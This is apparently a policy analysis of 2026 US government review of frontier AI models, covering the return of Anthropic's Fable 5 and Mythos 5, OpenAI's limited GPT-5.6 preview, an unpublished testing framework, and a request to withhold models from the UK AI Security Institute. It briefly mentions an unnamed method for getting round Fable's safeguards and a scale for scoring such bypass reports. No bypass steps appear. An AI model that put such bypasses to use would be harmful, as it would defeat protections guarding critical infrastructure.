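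On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the order, but Glasswing's foreign members were still waiting for Mythos.

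According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company in return added a filter that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It promised US officials expanded early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with testing. Anthropic made no similar promise to foreign institutes in that announcement, but it did open a program for security researchers to report ways around Fable's safeguards.

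Anthropic also began drafting a scale for judging such reports, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much more a method lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. A regulator needs something like this to decide whether an outsider's finding justifies withdrawing an approval. But the companies are writing a standard that officials would use to judge faults in the companies' own models, so outside testers should have a say in it.

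### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The story relied on one unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed the main point the next day, saying it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

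That wording leaves open whether officials only received a list of names or could also reject some of them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, took the company to mean that the government had to clear each customer first. An outside evaluator hoping to join the preview has to persuade OpenAI in either case, but if officials can veto names, it also has to persuade a government that has published no criteria.

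The preview lasted thirteen days. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). OpenAI said the same before releasing the model on July 9. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries and said the company had made many changes during the talks. If those changes made the model safer, they count in favor of official review.

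The delay mainly affected researchers who use only the public product, who had to wait thirteen more days for access. Most of the people who might have misused the model or been harmed by its faults did not have access during that time either, so the public did not go without these researchers' checks. UK AISI does not seem to have lost its role in testing, since OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 credits it with finding several vulnerabilities.

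### The unpublished framework

On August 4 the White House reviewed a draft of its testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. It had no plans to show the text to anyone except companies that might take part, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Officials may have withheld the text for security reasons or because they did not want comments from outside experts.

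In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review powerful models before release and that some technical details must stay classified. But she points out that American export rules long set public thresholds for encryption, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She estimates that about 100 organizations had early access to restricted models in August, with no published rules on who qualified.

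Her proposals would help other testers as well as developers. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, and would promptly announce any restriction and its basis. A foreign institute could then at least tell whether a restriction followed from a review. She also proposes that a model's release go ahead by default when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

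The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that four people familiar with a White House meeting said the government planned to review only some kinds of model, and three of them said these were closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the main developers affected, while Meta and Nvidia work on open models.

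Open-weight models would therefore have no American clearance that anyone could defer to. Anyone can test these models after release without the developer's permission, but testing at that point is less useful because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. To test a model before release, outsiders would need an invitation from the developer, and under this framework theirs might be the only independent test at that stage.

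### CAISI's reports

De Mooy also mentions that, days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. Transformer has reported the same with less hedging. The evidence for this instruction is weaker than for the suspension of Fable 5 or the limited release of GPT-5.6, which the developers themselves announced. In July, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, so CAISI had not stopped publishing altogether. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or only reports that CAISI wrote alone.

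With an instruction of this kind, others could still test a model, but they would be deprived of results they could check or build on, and developers could choose which of CAISI's conclusions to pass on. The public learned CAISI's view of Fable's safeguards because the model's developer chose to pass it on.

### The request to withhold models from UK AISI

On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a restricted model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners. About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before launch. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Comparable American organizations got access, and British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist (The Next Web's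 *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Around the same time, the EU's cybersecurity agency finally received Mythos 5, though its successor was already in use.

A possible explanation appeared on September 24. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

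Politico's sources were that official and one other person, both unnamed, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. It therefore seems fairly certain that the request was made, though its date and exact wording are not public.

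The official reason has some merit. If a new model can find weaknesses in American power grids, it makes sense to fix them before more people learn what the model can do. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so they need the warning too. The official reason supports a delay of days or weeks while engineers repair the worst faults, and the delay works best if the Americans tell the British what they have found.

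Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case of a model the institute missed. Anthropic said that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but that statement does not explain the restriction. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that Anthropic withheld the model because of the American request. That may be right, but other reports are more cautious, and Anthropic could have had its own reasons for keeping a model with relaxed safeguards inside the US.

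There is less evidence about Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reads Politico's report as covering these three models. It is not clear whether UK AISI tested any of them before launch.

The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to a September letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged in the letter that he lacked access to Anthropic's latest model, but argued that the institute could still test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". His argument is partly fair, because Astra was a major release and a small institute can't examine everything. But Mythos 5.1 was among the models most useful for cyberattacks, so it was one of the worst to miss.

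Astra is also hard to reconcile with the official's claim about every new frontier model. American agencies may have tested it first and then allowed the British access, in which case the policy affected only the order of testing. Or officials may have applied the policy unevenly or adopted it later than the official implied.

### Why the order of testing matters

A tester loses nothing by going second if it still has enough time. Suppose the American review takes its full 30 days and UK AISI needs the 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for outside evaluators. The developer waits 30 days if the two reviews run at the same time, and 58 if UK AISI can't start until the American review ends.

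A company racing its competitors will not want to wait the extra four weeks for UK AISI to test its model, and no American or British law requires it to. It can release the model as soon as the Americans finish testing, leaving UK AISI to test it after launch. UK AISI can at least use a public model like any other customer, but it may have no access to a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, even while American organizations are already using it.

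The US government could avoid most of this by giving UK AISI the model on the same day as its own testers, perhaps with an agreement that neither group would disclose a dangerous finding until engineers had dealt with it. That would protect American systems nearly as well and keep the two sets of results independent.

### The British response and the reversal

British officials publicly played down the request. The government said that UK AISI continued to work closely with the Americans and with leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". But the timing was awkward, because Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations that week, presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI and proposing a leading role for the institute.

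The British government lobbied in private. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the US administration had dropped its request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the administration. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The following day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that the government had worked with the Americans to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together.

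When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that the institute could test the latest generation of models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution was justified, because the White House withdrew its request after a few weeks of lobbying and could make it again just as quickly. The same article describes the new access as preferential, so testing bodies in other countries may not benefit from it.

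Outsiders will find it hard to check whether the promise holds. In January a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary" on what it tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). People therefore have to infer the answer from what the institute and the developers choose to publish about each model. The next restricted cyber model will be a better test of the arrangement than the next public chatbot, because the model the institute missed, Mythos 5.1, was a restricted cyber model.

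### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. An administration official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* gave a different account, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies" and citing the executive order, which rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license.

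In 2026, however, the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was compulsory, although its authority came from export control law and not from the executive order. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports. The word "approve" implies that the decision did not rest entirely with Anthropic.

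The official has a better case for GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to the limited release, and Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic's models went offline. But the Center for American Progress quotes Altman calling the limited preview "bad news" and saying OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The think tank argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that the steps together did because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

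"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the pressure on a developer planning a major launch, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it was. A license applicant normally knows the criteria and the deadline and can appeal a refusal. Anthropic received a letter that gave no details of the security concern, and it learned what the government had in mind partly from what officials told it. The company supports a legal power to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set by statute.

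The pressure on developers mattered more for UK AISI than the label did. A company that needs the administration's goodwill for its next launch has a strong reason to grant a request about a British institute and little to gain by refusing. American officials only had to ask two companies, and didn't have to forbid the institute to test anything or even write to it.

Nobody knows how far developers would have complied with such requests, because the White House backed down after a few weeks. OpenAI never confirmed that it had withheld a model. Nobody has shown that a dangerous fault was missed because British testers were not involved. An early test of Mythos 5.1 might have found nothing, since UK AISI had worked on Fable's safeguards before the June launch and still did not see Mythos 5 attack a real software project until late July.
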